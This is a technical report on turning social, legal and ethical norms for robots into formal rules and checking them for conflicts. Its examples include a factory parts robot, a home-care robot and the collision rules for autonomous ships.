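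|---|---|---|---|
| Values hierarchy | Designers, ideally with everyone affected | Requirements linked to norms and values | Before anyone checks what the machine can do |
| IEEE 7000 | Value Lead, project team, managers, stakeholder representatives | A register from values to technical controls | Short of legal compliance, which needs separate proof |
| BS 8611 | Designers, managers, operators, integrators | Ethical hazards and measures against them | Where the proposed measures are not sufficient |
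| Townsend and colleagues | Users, domain experts, developers, lawyers, ethicists, the public | Plain-language rules with exceptions | Before formal checking and verification |
| Silva Junior and colleagues | Requirements engineers and other stakeholders | Linked goals, and rules checked for conflicts | Before anyone tests the running system |

A factory could combine these approaches by using the three questions from IEEE 7000 to collect values, adding the hazards from BS 8611, and then deriving the rules with the method of Townsend and colleagues.

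### The parts robot's cameras

Suppose that the group for the parts robot consists of two assembly workers and an agency worker, each chosen by their colleagues, a works council member, the safety engineer, a maintenance technician and an engineer from the manufacturer. They choose privacy and safety as the principles for the cameras and match them to proxies and capabilities:

| Principle | Proxy | Capabilities needed |
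|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Blurring faces | Finding every face in a picture, and altering the picture before anyone sees or stores it |
| Safety | Detecting bodies | Recognising a person who is standing, crouching or lying down, and calling for help |

This leads to two preliminary rules. The robot blurs every face before it stores a picture. If it sees someone lying on the floor, it stops and calls the first-aider.

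The agency worker points out that a picture of bench 7 at 10.15 identifies the person working there to anyone who has the shift plan, even if the face is blurred. Some people are also recognisable by their clothes or posture. The robot could therefore record what individuals do even if its blurring worked perfectly.

The system will also fail to blur some faces. If it stores a picture every 10 seconds, it stores 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. If half of those show one face and the software misses 1% of the faces, about 14 recognisable pictures remain after each shift.

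The group then asks why the robot stores pictures. The technician uses them to find out why the robot got lost, but a log of its distances to walls and benches would work as well. So the group removes the robot's ability to store pictures, which makes the old requirement to blur and delete them unnecessary. The supervisor still needs live pictures when the robot is stuck, but only to see what is blocking it, so the software can mask whole bodies. The software has to look for people before it applies the mask, because otherwise the mask could hide an injured worker from the robot.

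The rule about people on the floor has the opposite problem because it needs an additional capability. Fitters often lie under a conveyor to repair it, and first-aiders who get a false alarm every time will soon ignore the robot. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the care robot could ask whether the user is okay and check for a response. That would work badly in a noisy hall, and a microphone would raise a new privacy concern. The fitter could instead raise a hand, which the cameras can see, but an injured worker might do the same to call for help.

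The group decides that fitters will put a printed repair sign on the floor beside them, and that the robot will be able to recognise it. However, a fitter who faints next to the sign will get no help from the robot. The group reduces this risk by giving the sign a time limit.

The resulting requirements are:

- "The robot shall store no camera pictures."
- "The robot shall mask the whole body of every person in a live picture before sending it to the supervisor's terminal."
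- "If the cameras show a person lying on the floor, the robot shall stop at least 2 metres away and give the first-aider the location within 30 seconds, unless a repair sign has stood beside the person for less than 20 minutes."

A tester can check the first by opening the robot's storage and the third with a dummy and a stopwatch. The second needs a limit on errors, for example that the software must mask everybody in at least 999 of 1,000 test pictures. The pictures should include people in caps and goggles, and people partly hidden behind a bench.

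### When the experts disagree

The safety engineer may object to the first requirement because pictures would help investigate accidents. Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, and how to specify it for the design.

How to resolve a dispute depends on which kind it is. If the safety engineer and the works council member agree that privacy matters and disagree only about how to specify it, another design may satisfy both. For example, the record of each protective stop could include the person's distance and direction but no picture. If they disagree about whether privacy matters more than a complete investigation, a better design may not help, and they will have to decide which takes priority.

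People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. The works council member may oppose storing pictures because managers could misuse them, and the IT manager because hackers could steal them. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. He also describes a method that sorts features by how people react to them. Designers usually include a feature that nearly everyone wants, such as the call to the first-aider, and avoid one that some people strongly oppose, such as stored faces. This protects minorities better than a majority vote, but it could let one person block a feature that others need for their safety.

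Townsend and colleagues think nobody can know in advance whether further discussion will resolve a disagreement or sharpen it. They recommend identifying the disagreements that cannot be resolved and setting a policy for how to proceed. For the parts robot, the policy could be to leave out a disputed feature for a three-month trial and then look at what went wrong without it. Whatever the policy, the group should record the objections, because an expert who was outvoted may turn out to be right.

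### When to cancel the project

Removing a capability can make a machine useless. Suppose the workers' representatives reject all cameras, and without cameras the robot has to drive at 0.5 metres per second. With the same 120 metres of driving and 60 seconds of loading and unloading as before, a trip takes 300 seconds, so the robot makes 12 trips an hour instead of 30. If a robot needs to make 20 trips an hour to pay for itself, a second one would lose money too. Unless the group can find another sensor that the workers accept and the factory can afford, the project should end.

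Calinescu and colleagues give three example reasons to cancel: the stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements, a missing capability is technically or financially infeasible, or the machine is no longer useful after losing a capability. They consider cancellation a good outcome because it keeps a machine that could violate norms out of service.

A factory that has already paid for a robot will probably be reluctant to cancel it. Spiekermann and Winkler report that managers at a telemedicine company were reluctant to change their plans because they had already fixed the purpose of the business. The factory should therefore agree on the conditions for cancelling before it orders the robot, and write down who can invoke them.

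### How good is the evidence?

The evidence is strongest for the first step, collecting values. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) studied the planning of a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. They found that questions based on the three moral theories brought out more values, and more original ones, such as human contact. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) adds that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, which is a reason to use more than one.

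Spiekermann and Winkler report that stakeholders in three case studies identified 16 to 19 values each on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, innovation management students found 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits. The case studies revealed about ten times as many harms as ordinary development does. Finding more items does not in itself make a better product, since no small team could turn all 117 into requirements. Much depends on how the items are ranked, and these figures do not measure how well that was done. The results also come largely from researchers who helped to develop the method, and students are a poor substitute for the people a system will affect.

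There is less evidence that the methods improve the finished system. One person, the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the approach would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system and said he would use it again. Townsend and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and do not say how many people took part. Silva Junior and colleagues held one negotiation session with three people. Calinescu and colleagues draw on a prototype whose developers defined its two use cases with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. There appears to be no published trial of BS 8611.

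Spiekermann and Winkler report that value sensitive design, the older tradition behind several of these methods, has produced more than 200 case studies. But Van de Poel finds few good examples where designers handled several values from start to finish and someone systematically evaluated the result. He also knows of no good method for validating that a design embodies the intended values.

A factory can collect some of this evidence itself with little effort. Before the robot arrives, it could show the requirements to 20 workers outside the group and ask what is missing. If several of them name the same norm, the group has overlooked it. The factory could ask them again after three months of operation.

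## Writing the requirements as formal rules and checking them for conflicts

A requirement can contain a number and a deadline and still be ambiguous. The group for the parts robot agreed that the robot will alert the first-aider to a person on the floor, unless a repair sign has stood beside the person for less than 20 minutes. One programmer might read this as forbidding an alert during those 20 minutes, and another as allowing one. A formal rule has only one meaning, which its grammar defines, so software can compare it with all the other rules and find combinations that no robot could obey.

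### Why plain language is not enough

The word "unless" causes much of the trouble. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most people take it to mean that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there. The researchers conclude that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A". To specify what happens if B is true, the writer has to add it with a phrase such as "in which case".

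Other words have two meanings within one rule. If a user tells a robot to open the curtains and the robot tells the user that it can't, the first "tell" is a request and the second is a statement, so a program needs a different name for each.

People also leave out what seems obvious to them. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what is obviously reasonable to humans is very difficult to formulate as requirements. Few people who ask a robot to stop for a pedestrian would think to add that it should stay stopped until the pedestrian has gone.

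### The grammar of SLEEC rules

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The SLEEC rule language is close to English, and researchers developed it with people from non-technical professions. Its vocabulary consists of events and measures. An event, such as an alarm or a call, happens at an instant. A measure is a value the machine can read at any time, such as a distance or whether an alarm is on. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter.

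A rule for the parts robot could use every part of the grammar:

| Part | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | when | PersonOnFloor |
| Guard (optional) | and | firstAiderOnDuty |
| Response | then | AlertFirstAider |
| Deadline (optional) | within | 30 seconds |
| Defeaters (optional) | unless | freshRepairSign |

With a second defeater for fires, the whole rule reads:

```
when PersonOnFloor and firstAiderOnDuty
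then AlertFirstAider within 30 seconds
unless freshRepairSign
unless fireAlarmOn then AlertFireWarden within 10 seconds
```

A response without a deadline must happen immediately. A response can also be a prohibition, such as "not Drive within 5 seconds". A defeater can replace the response with another, as the fire alarm does here, or cancel it, as the repair sign does.

If several defeaters hold at once, the outermost one, which comes last in the rule, takes precedence. Suppose a fitter lies next to a fresh sign while the fire alarm is sounding. The fire defeater comes last, so the robot alerts the fire warden. If the engineer had written the two defeaters in the opposite order, the sign defeater would take precedence and the robot would alert nobody.

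Researchers do not all read such a chain the same way. When Troquard and colleagues translate a rule with two exceptions into logic, the second exception applies only if the first one holds. On their reading, a person on the floor with no sign beside them during a fire would get the first-aider, while in the SLEEC language the same person would get the fire warden. The difference is easy to miss because both readings give the same result for the curtain rule that Troquard and colleagues start with. The group for the parts robot should confirm the result of every combination of exceptions.

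The exact meaning of a rule depends on which histories it accepts. A history, or trace, is a list of moments, each with its events and the values of all measures. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define a duty to perform an event within *t*, starting at time *τ*, as fulfilled if the machine performs the event at any time from *τ* to *τ* + *t*. A prohibition is fulfilled if the machine never performs the event in that period. The machine evaluates guards and defeaters at the moment of the trigger, so if a fire alarm starts five seconds after the robot has found the person, the fire defeater does not apply and the robot still has to alert the first-aider.

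### Deontic logic and duties that arise from a breach

Philosophers usually formalise norms in deontic logic, which adds an operator for "it ought to be that" to ordinary logic. Its standard version has trouble with duties that arise only because someone has breached another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963. A version for the parts robot has four statements:

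1. The robot ought not to block the aisle.
2. It ought to be that if the robot does not block the aisle, it does not sound its horn.
3. If the robot blocks the aisle, it ought to sound its horn.
4. The robot is blocking the aisle.

Standard deontic logic treats these four statements as contradictory, even though they seem reasonable together. The first two imply that the robot ought not to sound its horn, and the last two imply that it ought to. Any forklift driver would know to sound the horn. Later deontic logics avoid the problem, for example by tying each obligation to the circumstances in which it applies, but they are more complicated and logicians have not settled on one.

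The SLEEC language handles many such cases with the keyword "otherwise", which introduces a fallback:

```
when AisleNeeded then LeaveAisle within 20 seconds
otherwise SoundHorn within 5 seconds
```

The second duty starts when the first deadline passes, so the two never conflict. But a robot that blocks the aisle and then sounds its horn on time has complied with the rule as a whole, so an inspector who counted only violations would find none. To know how often the robot blocks the aisle, the factory has to log each missed first deadline separately. The grammar also allows a fallback only after a duty to do something. For a prohibition, the engineer has to write a second rule triggered by the forbidden act.

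SLEEC has no operator for permission either. The machine may do anything that no rule prohibits, and a permission that lifts a duty is written as a defeater without a response. Troquard and colleagues accept that specialised logics are valuable for complex norms, but show that classical logic is enough for SLEEC rules. A robot can therefore work out its obligations with widely available software such as the programming language Prolog.

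### Structured English in NASA's FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses sentences that look more like conventional requirements. Each sentence has up to seven fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The scope is the mode of operation in which the requirement applies. FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time.

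The translation can reveal a mistake that the English sentence hides. Consider two requirements for the parts robot, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next moment":

| FRET sentence | Temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Upon person_near Robot shall immediately satisfy stopped | G((¬near ∧ X near) → X stopped) ∧ (near → stopped) |
| Whenever person_near Robot shall immediately satisfy stopped | G(near → stopped) |

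The first formula requires the robot to be stationary only at the moment somebody comes near, so the robot could drive off a moment later with the person still there. The second formula rules this out. Chakraborty and colleagues used "upon" for the dressing robot that has to stop when it loses track of the user. On its own, that formula would let the robot move again before it had found the user.

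Chakraborty and colleagues formalised 146 requirements in ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, and ended up with 117 different formal requirements. They had to split sentences that contained several duties, and some sentences expressed the same duty in different words. About 70% of the 117 specified either an immediate response or a certain order of events.

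FRET can also check whether any machine could meet a set of requirements. In this case it found a conflict between two of them. One required the robot to confirm a command at once if something was ambiguous or risky, while the other required it to use more than one channel of communication first if speech was incomplete or background noise was loud. The researchers proposed a new version of the first requirement but did not report whether it removed the conflict. The checker also ran out of time on several groups of requirements, and it reported many problems that arose only because nobody had specified the robot's starting state.

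FRET is better for requirements about probability, because SLEEC cannot express them. For example, the requirement that the parts robot mask everybody in at least 999 of 1,000 test pictures fits FRET's probability field, although the conflict checker ignores that field. SLEEC is better for norms with many exceptions, because FRET has no separate field for exceptions and the engineer has to write them into the condition.

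### Two ways of checking a rule set

The first way to check SLEEC rules is to translate each one into a process, a model of everything a machine could do over time without breaking that rule. The toolkit SLEEC-TK uses a process language called tock-CSP, in which an event named "tock" marks one unit of time passing. A program called a model checker combines the processes for two rules and explores what they allow together. If the combination can reach a point from which it cannot continue, the rules conflict. If obeying one rule always means obeying the other, the second is redundant. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) demonstrated the method on a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress.

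Because this method compares rules in pairs, it can miss faults that involve three or more rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second rule requires it to give a signal when it receives the request, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

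The second way is to translate the whole set into first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects of a kind. A rule might become "for every fire alarm there is a call no more than two minutes later". The tool LEGOS-SLEEC then asks a solver whether any history satisfies all the rules together with an extra condition. Different conditions reveal different faults:

| Fault | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
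|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | Can this rule's trigger occur without a breach of some rule? | No |
| Conflict in some situations | Can the trigger occur while other rules block the response? | Yes |
| Gap | Can a named harm occur although the machine obeys every rule? | Yes |
| Over-restriction | Can the machine achieve a named purpose and obey every rule? | No |
| Redundancy | Can the machine break this rule while obeying all the others? | No |

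If the answer is yes, the solver gives an example history. If it is no, the tool uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses responsible. The engineer should repair conflicts first, because they can distort the other results. For example, if two rules conflict whenever a worker presses the pause button, no acceptable history contains a press of that button. The tool would then find no harm that follows from pressing it, even if such harms exist.

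The second method is more useful for norms because it checks for gaps and over-restriction. A rule set without contradictions can still fail to protect anyone. But these checks work only if somebody has entered the harms to prevent and the purposes to preserve, while the pairwise method needs only the rules.

### A smoke alarm and a refusal of help

Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate both methods on ALMI, their home-care robot. With shortened names, two of its rules are:

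```
R2  when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes
R3  when PersonOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
    unless (not assents) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
```

Suppose the robot finds a person on the floor at minute 0, and the person refuses help. R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If a smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*, R2 requires a call between *s* and *s* + 2. If the alarm sounds within two minutes of the robot finding the person, that whole period falls within the ban (*s* + 2 ≤ 4), and the robot cannot obey both rules.

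| Smoke alarm | Deadline for the call | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | Nothing that obeys both rules |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Nothing that obeys both rules |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Call just after minute 4 |
| Minute 5 | Minute 7 | Call at once |

In the third case the rules do not logically conflict, so a conflict checker would not flag a problem, even though the robot has to wait for a minute in a home that may be on fire.

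The paper's table of rules sets the ban at four minutes, but its discussion describes a three-minute ban and places the conflict within three minutes of the fall. In fact, a three-minute ban would conflict only with an alarm in the first minute, and a four-minute ban only with one in the first two. The conflict is real either way, but an engineer who tested the four-minute rule with an alarm after two and a half minutes would find no conflict and might wrongly blame the tool.

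In general, a ban of length *B* clashes with a later duty that must be completed within *D* if the duty starts no more than *B* − *D* after the ban begins. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, which is less than the two minutes that R2 allows for the call, so an alarm after the fall no longer causes a clash.

A clash remains possible if the alarm comes first. Suppose it sounds 90 seconds before the robot finds the person and the robot has not yet called, as R2 permits. It then has 30 seconds left, but the refusal forbids a call for the next 60. A robot that always calls immediately avoids this, but the rules do not require it to. A further defeater would close the gap:

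```
R3  when PersonOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
    unless (not assents) then not CallHelp within 1 minute
    unless smokeAlarmOn
```

If the alarm is already on, R3 no longer applies and R2 requires the call. The ban still needs to be short, because the robot checks the defeater only when it finds the person and would miss an alarm that started later.

The whole-set method found a different fault in R3, a case of over-restriction. One of the robot's purposes is to get help for someone who is unconscious and so cannot assent, but the rule blocked the call. The robot could still have called after four minutes, but no rule would have required it to. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to "(not assents) and responsive", so that only a person who can respond can refuse. This change to the rule also requires a change to the machine, because the robot needs a way to tell whether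 someone is responsive.

### Clearing the exit route

The parts robot faces a similar problem if the fire alarm sounds while it is crossing the route to an emergency exit. People will be walking towards it, and it has to stop for them, but it also has to get out of their way. A first attempt to formalise the two norms might be:

```
E1  when PersonNear then Stop
E2  when FireAlarm and onExitRoute then ClearRoute within 20 seconds
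```

A checker would find no conflict here, because it treats the two responses as unrelated names. The rules do not specify that a robot has to move to clear the route. E1 also does not specify how long the robot must stay stopped.

Suppose instead that both rules refer to Drive, the command that keeps the wheels turning. The software repeats it continuously, and the brakes engage as soon as it stops:

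```
E1  when PersonNear then not Drive within 5 seconds
E2  when FireAlarm and onExitRoute then Drive within 20 seconds
```

The conflict is now visible, because the robot has to stand still for five seconds each time the sensor reports a person. If one person walks past, the robot still has time to move. But in an evacuation, people may stream past for 20 seconds without a gap of more than five seconds, so the ban doesn't lapse before the deadline. The checker can show this with a short history: the alarm sounds, the robot has not moved after 15 seconds, and a person comes near.

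Someone has to decide which norm gives way. Letting the robot drive through a crowd at full speed would be dangerous, but so would leaving it in front of the exit. A slower speed offers a compromise. At its top speed of 2 metres per second the robot has to keep 4.32 metres away from people, but with the braking figures used earlier it needs only about 1.6 metres at 0.25 metres per second. The group could therefore let it creep away during an alarm as long as nobody is closer than that:

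```
E1  when PersonNear then not Drive within 5 seconds
    unless (fireAlarmOn and onExitRoute and nearestPerson > 160)
    then LimitSpeed
E2  when FireAlarm and onExitRoute then Drive within 20 seconds
    otherwise CallFireWarden within 5 seconds
```

The distance is in centimetres, and LimitSpeed immediately sets the top speed to 0.25 metres per second. The sensor reports PersonNear as long as anyone is within 4.32 metres, so the ban returns if someone comes too close. If the crowd is so dense that the robot can never move, it calls the fire warden, who can direct people around it. The robot can now obey both rules in every case, and it never drives closer to a person than its speed allows.

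A gap remains because one Drive command satisfies E2 even if the robot moves only a few centimetres and stops. If the group enters "the robot is still on the exit route after a minute" as a harm to prevent, the whole-set check will find a history in which it happens. A third rule fixes this by requiring the robot to have left the route within 60 seconds, again with a call to the fire warden as the fallback. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot could travel 10 metres in the last 40 of those seconds.

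### How well the checking tools work

Feng and colleagues ran the largest evaluation, applying LEGOS-SLEEC to 233 rules from nine case studies. The systems ranged from care robots to a drone that detects tree diseases. Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and three engineers, wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool then checked each case study in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop.

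One of the nine case studies was industrial, a prototype of a collaborative manufacturing robot. It had 20 rules and is the most similar of the nine to the parts robot.

| Fault | All nine case studies | Manufacturing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| Gap | 38 | 6 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **68** | **8** |

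The total number of faults is uncertain, because the paper's summary gives 62, its detailed results add up to 68, and a later paper on the same tool gives 40. In the detailed results, more than half of the faults were gaps, and the people who wrote the rules resolved most faults by adding a rule. The tool also reported six gaps that they considered false alarms.

The manual review had missed all of these faults, which is good evidence that people need such a tool even for small rule sets. Each of the 20 conflicts involved only two or three rules and arose only in particular circumstances, so a reader could easily overlook it. However, the people who wrote the rules and judged the results also co-wrote the paper, although they did not develop the tool. The study also did not test whether the repaired rules led to better machines.

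Finding a fault is only useful if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. The model checker's output for a conflict can consist of only an event name, two identical measure readings and a row of tocks. LEGOS-SLEEC originally listed every measure at every moment, and case studies had 25 measures on average. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (*LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025) cut the list to the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved a conflict faster with the new version. But they worked on a different rule set each time, and the new version also autocompleted their typing, so the shorter list may explain only part of the gain.

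### Language models as assistants

Language models can explain a conflict in plain English and suggest repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a test of this with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules with a language model, and 25 minutes to repair four in a different rule set without it. Both groups repaired all four rules with the model, and one group finished in half the time. Without the model, each group repaired only two. Repairs took an average of about 5 minutes each with the model and 12.5 minutes without it.

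The difference is large, but it comes from only two groups. Both used the model first, so they may have been tired during the second task. Participants also reported that some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors. The checker can catch these errors and any new conflicts a suggestion creates, but it cannot check whether a suggested repair is what the group wants. For example, a model could remove the ALMI conflict by deleting the right to refuse help, and the resulting rules would be consistent.

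Another use is to find connections between names that the checker treats as unrelated, as with Stop and ClearRoute. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to mute its notifications and warn the user when its battery is low. The robot can't do both at once, but the checker doesn't detect the conflict until somebody declares the two events contradictory.

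They asked a language model to propose such connections for the same nine case studies. It proposed 103, and a majority of the four non-technical reviewers accepted 53. With these added, the checker found 13 new faults. Six were conflicts in every situation, a kind the earlier check had not found in the same rules. About half of the model's proposals were wrong, so people have to review them, which took between 4 and 30 minutes per case study. That seems like little time to spend to find six rules that a machine could never have followed. For the manufacturing robot, the reviewers accepted three of six proposals, but these revealed no new faults.

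In another test by the same researchers, a lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the capabilities of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 requirements without a checker, reviewing them by hand. The tool later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies among them. Teams that used the tool while writing removed every fault it found within about three rounds, but needed at least twice as long. For a factory, the extra time is probably worthwhile, since a conflict is much cheaper to fix on paper than on the shop floor.

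### What a clean check does not show

Even when all the names are properly connected, LEGOS-SLEEC can miss some conflicts. It checks for a moment when one rule already blocks another, so it can overlook a block that comes only from something the rules will force the machine to do later. For example, the robot may be free to drive now, but another rule may soon require it to raise its arm, and a raised arm may prevent it from driving until the deadline has passed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

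The check also assumes that every measurement is correct. In the rules for the exit route, nearestPerson is a number. If the scanner fails to detect a child behind a pallet, the robot will creep towards the child without breaking any of its rules. Only tests on the real machine can show how often that happens. The check has a similar problem with timing, because "immediately" in a formula means the same moment in the model, while a real robot needs time to react and brake.

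The software also can't check whether the numbers are right. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that a formal requirement can be valid without being correct. A checker would accept 20 hours instead of 20 minutes as the time limit for the repair sign.

A rule set can also be consistent but unfair. For example, the custom of serving permanent staff first could become a rule that forbids deliveries to agency workers for ten minutes whenever a permanent worker is waiting. This rule would pass every check for conflicts, and the check for gaps would find the problem only if somebody had listed unequal waiting times as a harm.

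## Encoding vaguely worded professional rules: collision avoidance at sea

Software can check rules for conflicts only after someone has defined every word in them. Professional codes leave many words open because their writers relied on trained people to interpret them. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which bind all vessels on the high seas, are probably the best-documented example of such a code that engineers have tried to make machine-readable. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of these rules were the largest contributing factor. A ship that reliably obeyed the rules should therefore be safer, but its engineers first have to define the words the rules leave open.

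### Who gives way at sea

The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* reproduces the text of the COLREGs. For two power-driven ships in sight of each other, it distinguishes three encounters:

| Encounter | Situation | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | The ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
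| Crossing | Their paths cross | The ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if possible, does not pass ahead of it |
| Overtaking | One ship comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship keeps clear until it is well past |

The ship that must keep clear is called the give-way ship. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the other ship is the stand-on ship, which must hold its course and speed. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once it is apparent that the give-way ship is not doing enough, and must manoeuvre once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself.

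The give-way ship must take "early and substantial action". A manoeuvre should come "in ample time", show regard for "good seamanship" and be large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other ship. Officers learn from experience what these phrases mean for a tanker in fog or a ferry on a clear day. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 rules lack specific, measurable quantities and were written for human seafarers.

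The 22.5-degree limit that defines overtaking is an exception to the vague wording. It matches the sector over which a ship's sternlight shines, so an officer who sees only that light at night knows that the overtaking rule applies. If officers are in doubt about whether there is a risk of collision, whether they are overtaking, or whether an encounter is head-on, the COLREGs tell them to assume so. A machine can follow these instructions only if somebody defines how uncertain it must be to count as being in doubt.

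A definition from the rule-maker does not always help. In 1987 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) amended the rules to clarify the duty "not to impede" another ship. According to IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*, the amendment requires early action to leave sufficient sea room, so an engineer would also have to put numbers on "early" and "sufficient".

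### The give-way rule as a formula

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, translated the duties of two power-driven ships into temporal logic. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, adapted the give-way part. With shortened names and their numbers, in seconds, it reads:

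```
G ( persistent_encounter →
      F[60,135] manoeuvre  ∧  F[60,210] ¬ collision_course )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Always: what follows must hold at every moment of the trip |
| persistent_encounter | There is no encounter at this moment, but one begins at the next time step and lasts until 60 seconds from now |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
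| F[60,135] | Eventually: at least once between 60 and 135 seconds from now |
| manoeuvre | The ship has turned at least 20 degrees, to starboard if the encounter is head-on or crossing and to either side if it is overtaking |
| ∧ | And |
| F[60,210] | At least once between 60 and 210 seconds from now |
| ¬ | Not |
| collision_course | The ships are less than 420 seconds apart at their current relative speed, and would pass within 1,800 metres if both held course and speed |

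If an encounter lasts a minute, the ship must therefore make a visible turn within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150 seconds.

F requires the ship to be off the collision course only once, which the English summary does not make clear. The ship could therefore turn back a moment later. That would begin a new encounter and give the ship another three and a half minutes. The COLREGs are stricter, because they require a ship to check that its action is working until the other ship is past and clear.

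The stand-on duty needs a further operator, U for "until". Krasowski and Althoff write it as:

```
G ( stand_on → ( no_turning U ¬ stand_on ) )
```

Under the formula, a stand-on ship must not turn until it stops being the stand-on ship. The COLREGs also require the ship to hold its speed, which the formula leaves out. Krasowski and Althoff make up for this in the software, where a stand-on ship's only option is to keep both course and speed.

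### The numbers the engineers had to supply

Almost every number in these formulas replaces a phrase that officers interpret for themselves. The 5-degree value comes from Krasowski and Althoff, and the other values come from Müller and colleagues.

| Phrase in the COLREGs | Engineers' value | Effect of a different value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | Less than 420 seconds apart, for at least 60 seconds | A shorter horizon leaves less room to turn, and a shorter minimum duration makes the ship react to encounters that would soon have ended |
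| In ample time | 75 seconds to turn, 150 to be clear | Longer deadlines allow later turns, which have to be sharper |
| Readily apparent | A turn of 20 degrees | The other ship may miss a smaller turn, and a larger one lengthens the trip |
| Safe distance | 1,800 metres | A larger distance may be impossible to keep in busy waters |
| Nearly opposite courses | Within 5 degrees | A wider limit puts more encounters under the head-on rule, where both ships turn |

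The values also depend on each other. Suppose two ships meet exactly head-on, each at 8 metres per second (about 16 knots). They approach each other at 16 metres per second, so with a horizon of 420 seconds the encounter begins when they are 6,720 metres apart. If both turn 20 degrees to starboard, they will pass at a distance of sin 20° times the gap between them at the turn. Ignoring the time that the turn itself takes, the results are:

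| Horizon | Both turn after 60 seconds | Both turn after 135 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 420 seconds | Pass at 1,970 m | Pass at 1,560 m |
| 240 seconds | Pass at 985 m | Pass at 575 m |

The ships stay 1,800 metres apart only if they turn promptly and the horizon is long. In the other cases, they have to turn by more than 20 degrees to keep that distance, so the formula needs both the collision-course condition and the turn condition. With the 240-second horizon, even ships that turned after 60 seconds would need to turn by about 39 degrees.

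The 5-degree limit affects which ships must turn. If two courses are 4 degrees from exactly opposite, both ships must turn. At 6 degrees, the head-on rule no longer applies, and if the encounter counts as a crossing, one ship must hold its course. An officer who was unsure would treat both cases as head-on, as the COLREGs require, but the formula does not include this rule for cases of doubt.

Müller and colleagues write that their values reflect knowledge of navigation on the open sea. Krasowski and Althoff add that somebody has to tune the values by hand so that a ship can obey all the rules, for example by detecting an encounter early enough that giving way does not become an emergency. The 2024 version allowed 70 seconds for the turn and the 2026 version 75, probably because the later simulation ran in steps of 15 seconds instead of 10. Five seconds hardly matters at sea, but the change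 shows that a deadline standing in for a legal phrase can depend on how the software works. Engineers should therefore record the reason for every value.

### Fuzzy logic as an alternative

A threshold can classify a ship at 1,790 metres as "close" and one at 1,810 metres as not close, although the distances are nearly identical. Fuzzy logic avoids this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If engineers define "close" as fully true up to 1,000 metres, fully false from 3,000 metres, and falling steadily in between, the two ships are "close" to degrees of 0.605 and 0.595. The machine then treats them almost alike.

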